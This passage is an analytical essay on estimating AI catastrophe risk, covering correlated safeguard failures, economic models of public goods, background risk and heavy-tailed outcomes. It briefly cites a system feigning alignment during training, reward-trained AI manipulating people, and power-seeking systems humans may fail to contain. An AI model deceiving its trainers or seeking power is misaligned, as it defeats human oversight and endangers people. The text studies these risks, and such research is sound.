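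Part of the gap arises because Soares assumes that humanity faces an alignment problem under some time pressure. If Carlsmith's first two steps are also assumed, his 5 per cent rises to about 10 per cent, still far from 90. A larger difference concerns whether people could contain misaligned systems. Carlsmith gives only a 40 per cent chance that power-seeking which has already done a trillion dollars of damage goes on to disempower humanity, because people might contain it. Soares's list does not state this step. If people had even a 30 per cent chance of containing misaligned systems, the chance of ruin could not exceed 70 per cent, however badly everything on the list went.

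Those who leave the step out think that people would have almost no chance. They point to Go, where a program played against itself for about three days and overtook what people had learned in some 2,500 years. Carlsmith replies in effect that real power also takes money, computing hardware, factories and secrecy, and that defenders would have AI of their own. Go offers little guidance on that, because a Go player cannot shut down its opponent.

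Which outcome a writer divides into steps matters because people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If survival requires five steps at 80 per cent each, it is 33 per cent likely, but if catastrophe requires five such steps, survival is 67 per cent likely. The same caution about individual steps favours whichever outcome the writer did not divide. A writer can check for this by estimating both outcomes step by step and seeing whether the results add up to 100 per cent. Carlsmith tries this in an appendix, where he also cuts his six steps to three, and gets about 5 per cent for catastrophe and 95 per cent for its absence each time. He admits that this may not remove much bias, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

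### Soares on correlation

Soares anticipates the charge that he has committed a version of the fallacy himself. He agrees that the items on his list are correlated, because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and that the chance of survival is therefore greater than the product of the separate chances. Solving one problem would be evidence that people can solve the others, and adding more problems to the list cannot push his estimate below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

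But he thinks he is probably right. His main evidence is the American government's response to Covid-19. He says officials banned private testing, told citizens not to use protective equipment and confiscated equipment that states had bought. He doubts that an early AI disaster would make people more sensible when the pandemic did not.

The common-cause model shows how this reply works. If the odds are reversed, so that the world has only a 20 per cent chance of being competent, society's chance of solving each problem is 35 per cent. The chance of solving all of them would be 0.5 per cent if the problems were independent. The common cause raises it to 15.5 per cent, roughly thirty times as much, but the outlook is still bad. The model gives Soares's figure of more than 90 per cent ruin only if the chance of a competent world is less than about 13 per cent.

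A long list of obstacles adds little support for a judgement like that. One badly handled pandemic doesn't settle it either, since governments can be bad at one thing and good at another. Carlsmith, who is pessimistic about international coordination, mentions that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have largely refrained from human cloning. Soares says his whole argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else.

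Byrnes (2025) raises a different objection in *Foom & Doom 2*. Many of the ways Soares thinks things could go wrong depend on his belief that alignment is hard, so the dangers are less separate than they look. If alignment turned out to be easy, a developer would not need a lead of several years to work on it, and its managers would have less trouble recognising a real solution. Byrnes also believes that alignment is hard, and admits that an earlier argument of his own relied on this belief without saying so.

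Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving if alignment is easy and a 5 per cent chance if it is hard. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should put survival at about 43 per cent. To think ruin more than 90 per cent likely, they would have to be at least 93 per cent sure that alignment is hard.

Much of the disagreement is thus about the technical question of whether today's systems are a good guide to later ones. Byrnes thinks current language models mostly behave decently because they learned to imitate human writing. He expects a different kind of future AI, trained by rewarding success, to lack this advantage and treat people as things to manipulate. Researchers who expect powerful AI to resemble today's models have more reason for hope, although Byrnes warns that today's models also increasingly learn from rewards.

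### When one safeguard is enough

Many safety plans have the opposite structure. Engineers stack several safeguards, each meant to be sufficient, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. This is defence in depth, a standard principle in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal. A single safeguard that fails 1 time in 100 leaves a risk of 1 per cent. Ten safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10 leave a risk of only 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent. If they always fail together, the risk is 10 per cent, the same as with only one of them.

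With the numbers from the five-problem example, a common cause helps in one structure and does harm in the other.

| | Independent | Common cause | Always succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if all five must work | 33% | 62% | 80% |
| Chance of success if any one is enough | 99.97% | 93.4% | 80% |

With five independent safeguards, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.03 per cent. The common cause raises it to 6.6 per cent, about two hundred times higher, although each safeguard is as reliable as before. Anyone who finds a long list of problems less worrying because a competent world would solve them together must also accept that an incompetent world would neglect its safeguards together.

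Real dangers combine the two structures. If each of the five problems had two independent remedies, each 80 per cent likely to work, society would have a 96 per cent chance of solving each problem and an 82 per cent chance of solving them all. If the two remedies always failed together, the chance of solving them all would fall back to 33 per cent. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe several pathways to catastrophe, each with its own barriers, and decline to combine them into one equation or give an overall probability. They write that blocking an essential step makes one pathway safer, but that claiming the total risk has fallen requires first looking for other routes and for weaknesses that the barriers share.

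Dung and Mai looked for such shared weaknesses among seven alignment techniques. They listed seven conditions that could make a technique fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or a system that pretends to be aligned early in its training, and judged from the existing literature which techniques each condition threatens. Many conditions threaten several techniques at once. The techniques that are cheap and easy to add to today's training share almost all their weaknesses, largely because they rely on the same basic way of building a model. Other techniques have different weaknesses, but the ones with the fewest are expensive or would produce less capable systems.

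The study gives no measured correlations. Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and it covers only a sample of techniques, which excludes monitoring a system after release, for example. A shared weakness shows only that two techniques could fail in the same conditions, not how often they would. Still, shared weaknesses are a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of safeguards as if they were independent.

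Whether safeguards fail in the same situations also affects which research is most valuable. Suppose a developer has a safeguard that fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding an equally reliable one that always fails in the same situations leaves the risk at 10 per cent, while adding one that fails 30 per cent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, cuts it to 3 per cent. Dung and Mai therefore think that researchers should often prefer less reliable techniques with different weaknesses. They doubt that private companies afraid of falling behind will pay for the most expensive of these, and suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to do so.

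## What solving only some of the problems is worth

Every society has limited money, researchers and political attention, so it may solve only some of its problems. If success requires solving every problem on the list, solving four out of five is worth no more than solving none. But people have to choose where to put their effort before they know whether the other problems will be solved, and at that point progress on a single problem does have value.

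Suppose the five problems are independent, with chances p₁ to p₅ of being solved in time. Raising p₁ by one percentage point then raises the joint success probability by

p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ points.

If each of the other four problems has an 80 per cent chance of being solved, raising the chance of solving the fifth by one percentage point raises the chance of solving all five by 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 points. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the increase is 0.81 points. The gain matters only if society also solves the other four, which is about twice as likely in the second case.

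If every problem must be solved, work on one is worth more when the others are likely to be solved. Good news about alignment is then a reason to work harder on preventing coups, because there is more to lose if a coup succeeds. Many people would expect the opposite and worry less about coups once alignment research was going well.

The same thing happens when society removes the risks entirely, one after another:

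| Problems solved for certain | Joint success probability | Gain from the latest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | |
| 1 | 41% | 8 points |
| 2 | 51% | 10 points |
| 3 | 64% | 13 points |
| 4 | 80% | 16 points |
| 5 | 100% | 20 points |

Solving each problem multiplies the chance of success by 1.25, which adds more percentage points when the chance is already high. Eliminating the last risk adds its full 20 points, because no other risk remains.

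This can mislead a government that judges projects separately. Suppose that guaranteeing a solution to any one problem costs as much as the government would pay for a 10-point rise in the chance of success. A department that considers only its own problem finds that solving it would raise the chance by 8 points, so it turns the project down. The other four departments do the same. But solving all five problems would raise the chance by 67 points, and would cost only as much as the government would pay for a 50-point rise.

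The effect is large only if the total risk is large. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If he is right, and the separate risks are independent, removing any one of them leaves humanity with at least a five-in-six chance of escaping the others. Removing a risk first is then worth at least 83 per cent as much as removing it last.

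A common cause changes the calculation because the value of extra success on one problem depends on whether society also solves the others in the futures where that success occurs. In the competent world of the earlier model, society solves the other four problems 81 per cent of the time, and in the incompetent world only 0.16 per cent of the time. A basic safety manual for developers who would otherwise take no precautions might improve the odds of solving one problem mainly in the incompetent world, where society would almost certainly fail at another anyway.

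### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied similar questions about public goods, which benefit everyone, whether or not they helped to pay. Often the contributions add up, as with donations towards a lighthouse. In a weakest-link structure, the worst-performing part determines the result. For example, if each village on an island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch. In a best-shot structure, only the best attempt counts, as when several air-defence batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

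Multiplying probabilities gives a milder version of the weakest-link rule. Suppose four parts of a system score 90 per cent and a fifth scores 40. Under the weakest-link rule, the system scores 40 per cent, and improving a strong part changes nothing. Multiplying the scores gives 26 per cent. Raising a strong part to 100 lifts that to 29 per cent, while raising the weak part to 50 lifts it to 33. The weak part still deserves attention first, but improving the others also helps.

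When any one success is enough, the lesson about good news reverses. An extra percentage point on one of five independent efforts is worth:

| Chance of success for each of the other four | If all five must succeed | If one success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.002 points | 0.41 points |
| 50% | 0.06 points | 0.06 points |
| 80% | 0.41 points | 0.002 points |
| 95% | 0.81 points | 0.000006 points |

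The best-known use of the product rule in economics is the O-ring model of Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because a cold launch made one type, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer supposes that a firm's output depends on n tasks in the same way, so that expected output is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

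where each q is the share of its full value that the product keeps, on average, after a worker has done that task. He assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that a firm cannot make up for poor quality with quantity. For example, two mediocre chefs do not equal one good one.

A skilled worker therefore adds the most value when their colleagues are also skilled. If the other four workers each have a q of 0.95, replacing a fifth worker at 0.80 with one at 0.90 adds 8 per cent of the product's full value. If the other four are at 0.80, it adds only 4 per cent. Kremer concludes that firms with excellent staff will outbid other firms for skilled workers, and uses this to help explain how small differences in skill could produce very large differences in income between countries.

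Kremer's q covers two kinds of failure. A worker with a q of 0.95 might ruin one product in twenty, or might always make products worth 5 per cent less than they should be. A firm that cares only about average profit can ignore the difference. For a society, five problems, each with a q of 0.80, could mean either a 33 per cent chance of a perfect future and a 67 per cent chance of no future, or the certainty of a future worth a third as much as a perfect one.

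Some problems, such as the ownership of other star systems, affect the quality of the future more than the chance of survival. Expected value is still the product of the two. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and would achieve half of its potential if it survived. An extra percentage point of survival is then worth 0.5 points of expected value, and an extra point of quality is worth 0.8. For someone who puts survival at 10 per cent, an extra point of survival is still worth 0.5, but an extra point of quality is worth only 0.1. These figures support leaving the division of wealth for later only for people who are pessimistic about alignment.

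Kremer also considers work done in stages. One of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the work so far was acceptable. The best workers belong at the end, because a mistake there destroys all the earlier work. The decision to release a powerful AI system comes at a similar point, after years of research that a careless release could waste. But Kremer assumes that workers can notice a spoiled item and stop, whereas a hidden alignment failure could pass through every later stage.

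A single problem can also involve more than one of these structures. Finding a way to align AI systems is close to a best-shot task, since one team could find a method and publish it for everyone. Using the method is a weakest-link task if any one developer's unaligned system could cause a catastrophe. The O-ring model suits a list of different tasks that may each fail for different reasons.

These structures also give people different reasons to contribute. A village that neglects its part of the sea wall floods itself, whereas a missile-defence battery can save its ammunition if its neighbour will probably hit the missile. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding (leaving others to contribute) in weakest-link situations and the most in best-shot ones, and their experiments strongly confirmed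 this. This suggests we should be particularly concerned about who will pay for alignment research that anyone may use. The weakest-link result offers limited reassurance that developers will adopt safeguards, because a developer in a race may gain customers by skipping one, and a careful developer gets little protection from its own care if a rival has already decided to be careless.

### When other dangers remain

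Background risk means the dangers that remain whatever people do about the one under discussion. So far these have been the other problems on the same list, but later centuries will have dangers too. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines their effect with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

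v × (1 − r) / r.

The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose people can lower the risk in their own century only. Cutting it by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v / r, which is half a century's value if the risk is 2 per cent per century, but only a twentieth if it is 20 per cent. Survivors of a very dangerous century would soon face another, so saving them adds less expected value. If Thorstad is right, people who believe the danger is very high have less reason to believe that reducing it has astronomical value.

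In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the argument to a published estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would lower the risk by 1 per cent of its original level. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. Under one of their three estimates of the risk, the programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved.

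Thorstad then includes the other threats to humanity in the calculation. If the total risk is 1 per cent per century, the cost of saving a year of life stays the same, but if it is 20 per cent, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme also lowers biological risk only in its own century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. He estimates the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

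The main way out is what Carl Sagan, the astronomer, called the time of perils: danger is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the present period. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century during the perils and 0.1 per cent ever after, and that people can cut this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent. Thorstad's formula for this case gives the following values:

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Value of cutting this century's risk to 18% |
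|---|---|
| Forever | 0.1 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 8 centuries |
| This century only | 20 centuries |

Thorstad thinks the evidence for a time of perils is poor. But anyone who calls for great sacrifices on behalf of distant generations has to assume something like a time of perils, and the argument's three premises don't include that assumption. They could say that an aligned superintelligence would protect people from later dangers, but that further claim needs its own defence. The objection has much less force against people who care mainly about those alive now. They have little at stake in the risks of the twenty-third century, so for them only the other dangers of the next few decades reduce the value of removing one danger.

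### Paying from one budget

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) reach a seemingly opposite result, that a society is willing to pay more to avert any one catastrophe when it also faces others.

In their first example, consumption is 1 today and would still be 1 at a later date, but two catastrophes will each halve it by then unless society averts them. Relative risk aversion, η, is 2, so consumption c brings utility of −1/c. To avert one or both catastrophes, society gives up the same share of its consumption on both dates. Its willingness to pay, w, is the share that would leave it as well off as if it had done nothing.

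If there is only one catastrophe, doing nothing gives −1 − 2 = −3. Averting it gives −2/(1 − w). These are equal when w is 33 per cent.

Suppose there are two catastrophes and society considers averting only one. Doing nothing gives −1 − 4 = −5, because later consumption falls to a quarter. Averting one gives −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40 per cent. The second catastrophe raises w whenever η is above 1, because it would leave people poorer, and poorer people value what they have left more highly.

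Averting both gives −2/(1 − w), so society would pay 60 per cent. This is less than 40 + 40 = 80 per cent because giving up the first 40 per cent makes any further sacrifice hurt more.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35 per cent of consumption. Both measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because society would pay 40 per cent for either one. But it should buy only one of them:

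| Measures taken | Total utility |
|---|---|
| None | −5 |
| One | −3 / 0.65 ≈ −4.62 |
| Both | −2 / 0.65² ≈ −4.73 |

Martin and Pindyck then allow catastrophes to strike repeatedly and at random. In one example with three catastrophes, averting the first costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it, while averting either of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. If society can avert only one, it should avert the first. But if it can avert any number, it should avert the second and third but not the first, so a government that always starts with the best single project would choose wrongly.

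Small catastrophes can have the same effect if there are enough of them. Suppose averting each one costs 1.5 per cent of consumption and is worth 2 per cent. Society should then avert about 17 of them if η is 2, but only 6 if η is 4. In an earlier working paper, Martin and Pindyck (2014) explain that there has to be some limit, because averting a large enough number of catastrophes would leave people with almost nothing to consume.

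Martin and Pindyck also try the method on seven real dangers, using figures they describe as rough. When η is 2, a society would be willing to pay 34 per cent of its consumption to avert all seven, and doing so would cost only about 16 per cent. But it does better by not averting earthquakes or a climate catastrophe, even though averting either would be worthwhile if considered alone. When η is 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The choice changes because a higher η gives more weight to rare but very severe losses.

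### Poorer survivors or no survivors

The two results about background risk are compatible because they assume different effects of the other catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck assume it leaves people alive but poorer, so avoiding a further loss matters more to them, while Thorstad assumes it leaves nobody to benefit. Martin and Pindyck do allow for deaths, by treating the loss of a given share of the population as a fall in consumption at least five times as large. That makes sense for a pandemic that kills 2 per cent of people, but it cannot represent extinction, because consumption would have to fall by at least 500 per cent.

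A small change to Martin and Pindyck's example shows the difference. Suppose each catastrophe halves the chance that anyone is alive at the later date, instead of halving consumption. As in the earlier gamble on AI, death counts as 0 and life at today's standard as 5, so life at consumption c is worth 6 − 1/c. Adding the constant 6 doesn't change their own results, because nobody dies in the original example.

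| Willingness to pay | Each catastrophe halves consumption | Each catastrophe halves the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| To avert one, when it is the only threat | 33% | 56% |
| To avert one, when the other remains | 40% | 45% |
| To avert both | 60% | 65% |

The figures for survival are higher throughout because death is a worse loss than poverty. But the second threat, which earlier raised willingness to pay for averting the first, now lowers it from 56 to 45 per cent.

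At a cost of 35 per cent of consumption each, society should now avert both. Doing nothing gives a total of 6.25, averting one gives 6.69, and averting both gives 7.27. The second measure adds more than the first, even though society has less left to pay for it. The limited budget still matters when the measures are more expensive: if each costs between about 40 and 45 per cent, society should avert only one, and above that, neither.

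A shared threat to survival makes solutions complements, so each is worth more when society has the others too. But they also compete when society pays for them from one limited budget. Which effect is stronger depends on the consequences of failure and the cost of the measures.

### Dividing the effort

For the problems that could end in extinction or a permanent loss of control, complementarity is probably the stronger effect. Most estimates of what to spend on AI risk are a few per cent of income, well below the sums in Martin and Pindyck's example. With η at 2, a society that has given up 5 per cent of its consumption finds the next dollar about 11 per cent more painful to give up than the first, and one that has given up 35 per cent finds it 2.4 times as painful. At the lower level, spending on one problem does little to weaken the case for spending on another. Martin and Pindyck's warning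 applies more to problems that, if unsolved, would leave people alive but worse off, such as a badly managed loss of jobs, and to any sacrifice large enough to make a whole society noticeably poorer.

Skilled researchers and political attention may be scarcer than money. A society dividing a fixed supply of them among necessary problems should compare proportional gains, because raising the chance of solving any one problem by a tenth of its current value raises the chance of solving them all by a tenth. Suppose one problem has a 40 per cent chance of being solved and the other four have 80 per cent each. Adding one percentage point to the harder problem's chance raises the joint chance by 0.41 points, while adding one to an easier problem's chance raises it by only 0.20. But if the same team could add three points to an easier problem or one point to the harder one, it should work on the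 easier problem, since 3/80 is more than 1/40. If the first researchers on each problem achieve the most, this rule usually favours spreading researchers across the problems rather than putting them all on one.

Measures that help with every problem at once deserve special attention. If each of five problems has an 80 per cent chance of being solved, raising one of those chances to 85 per cent adds 2 percentage points to the joint probability, while raising all five adds nearly 12. Better public institutions might raise all five, and so might extra time, if people used it well. Problems that may not need solving deserve less attention. If there is only a 30 per cent chance that failure on a problem would spoil the result, a point of progress on it is worth 30 per cent of what it would be if solving that problem were certainly necessary.

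The hardest case is a necessary problem that looks almost hopeless. If alignment had a 1 per cent chance of success and the other four problems had 80 per cent each, an extra percentage point on any of the four would add only 0.005 points to the chance of solving all five, while an extra point on alignment would add 0.41. Someone who believed those figures should work on alignment if they could make any progress on it. If they couldn't, they should work on something that would make alignment unnecessary, such as an agreement not to build superintelligence.

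## How unevenly the outcomes of technology are distributed

The calculations so far have treated the harm from each failure as fixed. Real disasters vary enormously in size, and part of the argument for sacrifice is that, with powerful technology, the few largest outcomes, good or bad, outweigh all the rest. Whether they do depends on how quickly outcomes become rarer as they get bigger.

### Power laws and lognormals

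In the strict sense, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a size x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. The best-known heavy tail is the power law. In its simplest form, the Pareto distribution, no outcome is smaller than m, and

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α for x ≥ m.

α is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. If α = 1, an outcome is a tenth as likely to exceed ten times a given size as to exceed that size. If α = 2, it is a hundredth as likely.

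When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. To see why, suppose m = 1 and the outcomes are divided into ranges of 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on. If α = 1, each range is a tenth as likely as the one before, but its outcomes are ten times as large, so every range adds the same amount to the mean. The ranges never end, so the mean is infinite. If α = 1.5, each range adds only 32 per cent as much as the one before, so the mean is finite. The variance averages squared distances from the mean, which gives large outcomes more weight, so it is infinite even when α is 2.

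| Tail index α | Chance of exceeding 100 times the minimum | Mean | Variance | Share of the total held by the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Finite | Finite | 5% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | Finite | Infinite | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | Finite | Infinite | 22% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 160 | Finite | Infinite | 66% |
| 0.65 | 1 in 20 | Infinite | Infinite | Approaches 100% as the sample grows |

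Infinite means can arise in simple situations. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the example of dividing 1 by a number picked at random between 0 and 1. If that number is someone's walking speed in kilometres per hour, the result is how many hours they take to walk a kilometre. The walk always ends, but very slow walks are common enough to make the expected time infinite.

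Any sample has a finite average, but according to *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024), that average keeps growing as more data come in when α is below 1, and fluctuates wildly when α is between 1 and 2. When α is 0.65, the total of even a very large sample is on average only about three times its largest item.

The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve. It is also heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but its mean and variance are always finite. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) describes it as a sort of power law whose index rises very slowly with size. Over a limited range, the two distributions can look identical.

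### Three sources of heavy tails

Suppose a technology's benefit starts at 1, and ten independent factors each have an even chance of doubling or halving it. The typical result is still 1, since the doublings and halvings cancel, but the mean is 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3. About two-thirds of that mean comes from the luckiest 5.5 per cent of cases. With many such factors, the distribution of results is close to lognormal, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve.

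If chance also decides how long the multiplication continues, the result can be a power law. For example, an outbreak with an even chance each week of ending or doubling reaches 2ⁿ times its original size with probability 1/2ⁿ, so α = 1. If health officials raise the weekly chance of ending it to three in four, α rises to 2, the mean becomes finite, and the chance of a large outbreak falls by a greater factor than the chance of a small one.

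*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system that does no damage until some randomly varying quantity, such as the computing power behind it, passes a critical value and the system jumps to a new state. Suppose the damage is 1/d², where d is the distance past the critical value. The damage then exceeds y whenever d is less than 1/√y. If small values of d are all about equally likely, the chance of this is proportional to 1/√y, which is a power law with an index of ½.

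It would be odd, though, for an AI system to do the most harm when it has only just crossed the line. In the standard example that Perrier uses, the size of the jump instead grows with the square root of d, so the damage has a power-law tail only if d has one. His proof assumes that harm is greatest just past the line, but his formula for the tail uses the square-root pattern, so he does not establish a general link between thresholds and heavy tails. His model also uses no data. Disease outbreaks are better understood. If each infection causes on average slightly less than one more, very large outbreaks are rare, but if the average is exactly one, outbreak sizes follow a power law with an index of ½.

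**Ignorance.** Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve around zero, and a forecaster thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its standard deviation is 1 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 3. The chance of a value above 6 is one in a billion if the standard deviation is 1 and about 1 in 44 if it is 3, so the forecaster should estimate the overall chance at roughly 1 in 440. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the forecaster's preferred model is wrong.

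When the forecaster cannot put any upper limit on the standard deviation, the forecast can have a true power-law tail. Under standard assumptions, someone who knows only n past observations from a bell curve should use a forecast with a tail index of n − 1. The tail hardly matters after thirty observations, but the forecast has infinite variance after three and no finite mean after two. This kind of tail reflects what the forecaster doesn't know, so more data would make it thinner. Most people who warn of extreme outcomes from superintelligence have to rely on it, since nobody has observed a superintelligence.

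### Wars, epidemics and inventions

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. A power law with an index of about 0.67 fits the death tolls of the 331 conflicts that killed more than 25,000 people. Scaling each toll up in proportion to today's population gives an index of about 0.63.

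Cirillo and Taleb's figures for early wars are often guesses. The death toll of 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, could be ten times too high. But the result does not depend on any one war. When they randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, 100,000 times over, the index stayed below 1 in more than 99 per cent of the trials.

The evidence on epidemics is weaker. Cirillo and Taleb also studied 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens to Covid-19, and concluded that deaths follow a power law. Corral reanalysed their data and found that a power law with an index of 0.34 fits the 43 epidemics that killed more than about 33,000 people, but that a lognormal fits all 72 at least as well. When he generated artificial epidemics from the lognormal, he could not tell their statistics from those of the real ones.

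His two fitted curves give the following chances for an epidemic that has already killed 33,000 people:

| Deaths eventually exceed | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 31% | 35% |
| 10 million | 14% | 11% |
| 100 million | 6% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 2.9% | 0.4% |

The curves nearly agree where data are plentiful. At a billion deaths, which no epidemic has reached, they differ by a factor of seven. The historical record is also surely missing many epidemics, since it contains only one, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485. Corral got similar results from the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, but says that a firm answer needs much better data.

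Chen and Wang collect tail indices from many other studies:

| Quantity | Tail index |
|---|---|
| Losses from nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Losses from cyber incidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | About 0.85 |
| Losses from earthquakes | 0.6–1.5 |
| Banks' operational losses, in eight lines of business | 0.7–1.2 |
| Financial returns from some technological innovations | Below 1 |

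These estimates are less certain than they look. The index is below 1 for six of the eight lines of banking business, but the difference from 1 is statistically significant for only two of them. Share prices, for which the data are far better, appear to have a finite mean.

The figure for innovations is the only one here about benefits. It comes from Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), which Chen and Wang mention in one sentence without giving the sample size. It measures the money that innovations earned, but an inventor may collect little of what an invention is worth to everyone else, so the value to society could be more or less uneven than the returns. The evidence for a heavy tail is therefore better for the harm from technology than for the benefits.

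### Nobody can kill more people than there are

A war or an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true mean death toll must be finite. A fitted model with an infinite mean must therefore be wrong somewhere.

Cirillo and Taleb agree, and build the limit into their method. They rescale death tolls so that a toll equal to the whole population, 7.2 billion when they wrote, becomes infinite. This hardly changes the toll of any past war. The Second World War's 73 million deaths become about 73.4 million. They fit a power law to the rescaled tolls, then convert it back to real deaths. For wars that kill at least 145,000 people, after adjusting for population, the estimated mean is 37 million deaths, compared with a simple average of 18 million for the recorded wars.

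The objection is right about the infinity, but the extremes still matter. If deaths in large wars followed an exact power law with an index of 0.65, from a minimum of 145,000 to a maximum of 7.2 billion, only about 3 wars in 1,000 would kill more than 720 million people, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. Those wars would account for 57 per cent of all expected deaths.

The main weakness is that the mean depends on events nobody has seen. When Cirillo and Taleb raise the limit from 7.2 to 9 billion, their mean rises by 9 per cent, although the wars in their data are the same. By their count, no conflict has killed more than 19 per cent of the world's population, and a power law that fits up to that point might not continue beyond it. Armies could run out of weapons, or governments could make peace, before a war grew that large. But nuclear arsenals might make the worst wars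 more likely than past wars suggest.

Choosing a lognormal instead does not remove the difficulty. Corral's fitted lognormal has a mean of about 26 million deaths per epidemic, but more than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are now alive. Any estimate of the mean depends on how the distribution behaves near the limit set by the world's population, which we cannot determine from past epidemics.

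The limit is also far higher if we count future generations. A separate problem is how a cost-benefit analysis should treat a mean that is infinite, or finite only because of such a limit.

### A technology with no record

These records cannot be used to estimate a tail index for superintelligence. They allow comparisons among wars or among nuclear accidents, but the argument for sacrifice depends on comparisons among whole technologies. Applying the records to AI requires a judgment about which past events AI disasters would resemble, and no dataset can establish whether that judgment is right.

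A history of mild losses offers little reassurance if losses are heavy-tailed. Suppose they follow a power law with an index of 0.65. When an event breaks the record for the worst loss so far, there is a 22 per cent chance that it will be more than ten times as bad as the old record. If losses followed a bell curve, the chance would be practically nil.

Insurers already face this problem with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so loss statistics go out of date almost as fast as insurers can collect them. The worst incidents seem to be getting more severe, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments,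 so one defect could cause losses at thousands of firms at once.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use performance tests in place of the missing records. Tests measure common failures well but rare, severe ones poorly. An agent that passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure could plausibly have a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, and the tests would not show how much damage a failure could do.

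The case for expecting heavy-tailed outcomes from superintelligence rests mostly on the mechanisms that produce heavy tails. AI multiplies what its users can do, it may have capability thresholds, and people know very little about it. These are reasons to take extreme outcomes seriously, but not to prefer any particular tail index.

### The best possible future

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) give a philosophical argument that even if humanity survives, most of the futures it might reach would fall far short of the best one available.

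Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily, freely and at peace, with little suffering among animals. They think this future could still lose most of its possible value through a single flaw, though many people would say it is about as good as a future could be. Its people might own digital beings who deserve rights, or stay in one solar system when they could have filled whole galaxies with flourishing lives. They might not notice the flaw, just as many people in slave-owning societies saw nothing wrong with slavery.

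They compare futures using gambles. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, so a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between those two. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5.

A toy model shows how a single flaw could matter so much. The value of the future is the product of five independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The scores might stand for happiness, freedom, diversity and so on. Their average is 0.5, but the average of their product is only 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03:

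| Point in the distribution | Value of the future |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 |
| Mean | 0.03 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this example, although they define it elsewhere as the 99.99th. Under the stricter definition, a future must have a value above 0.32 to be mostly great, and only about 1 in 160 does.

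The distribution of outcomes is very uneven, but it is skewed rather than heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because no future in the model can be worth more than 1. No future can therefore be enormously better than the ones already seen. The best 1 per cent of futures hold 12 per cent of the expected value, about as much as under a power law with an index of 2. But the best one in a million hold at most 0.003 per cent, against 0.1 per cent under the power law. Most of the unevenness arises because so many futures are nearly worthless.

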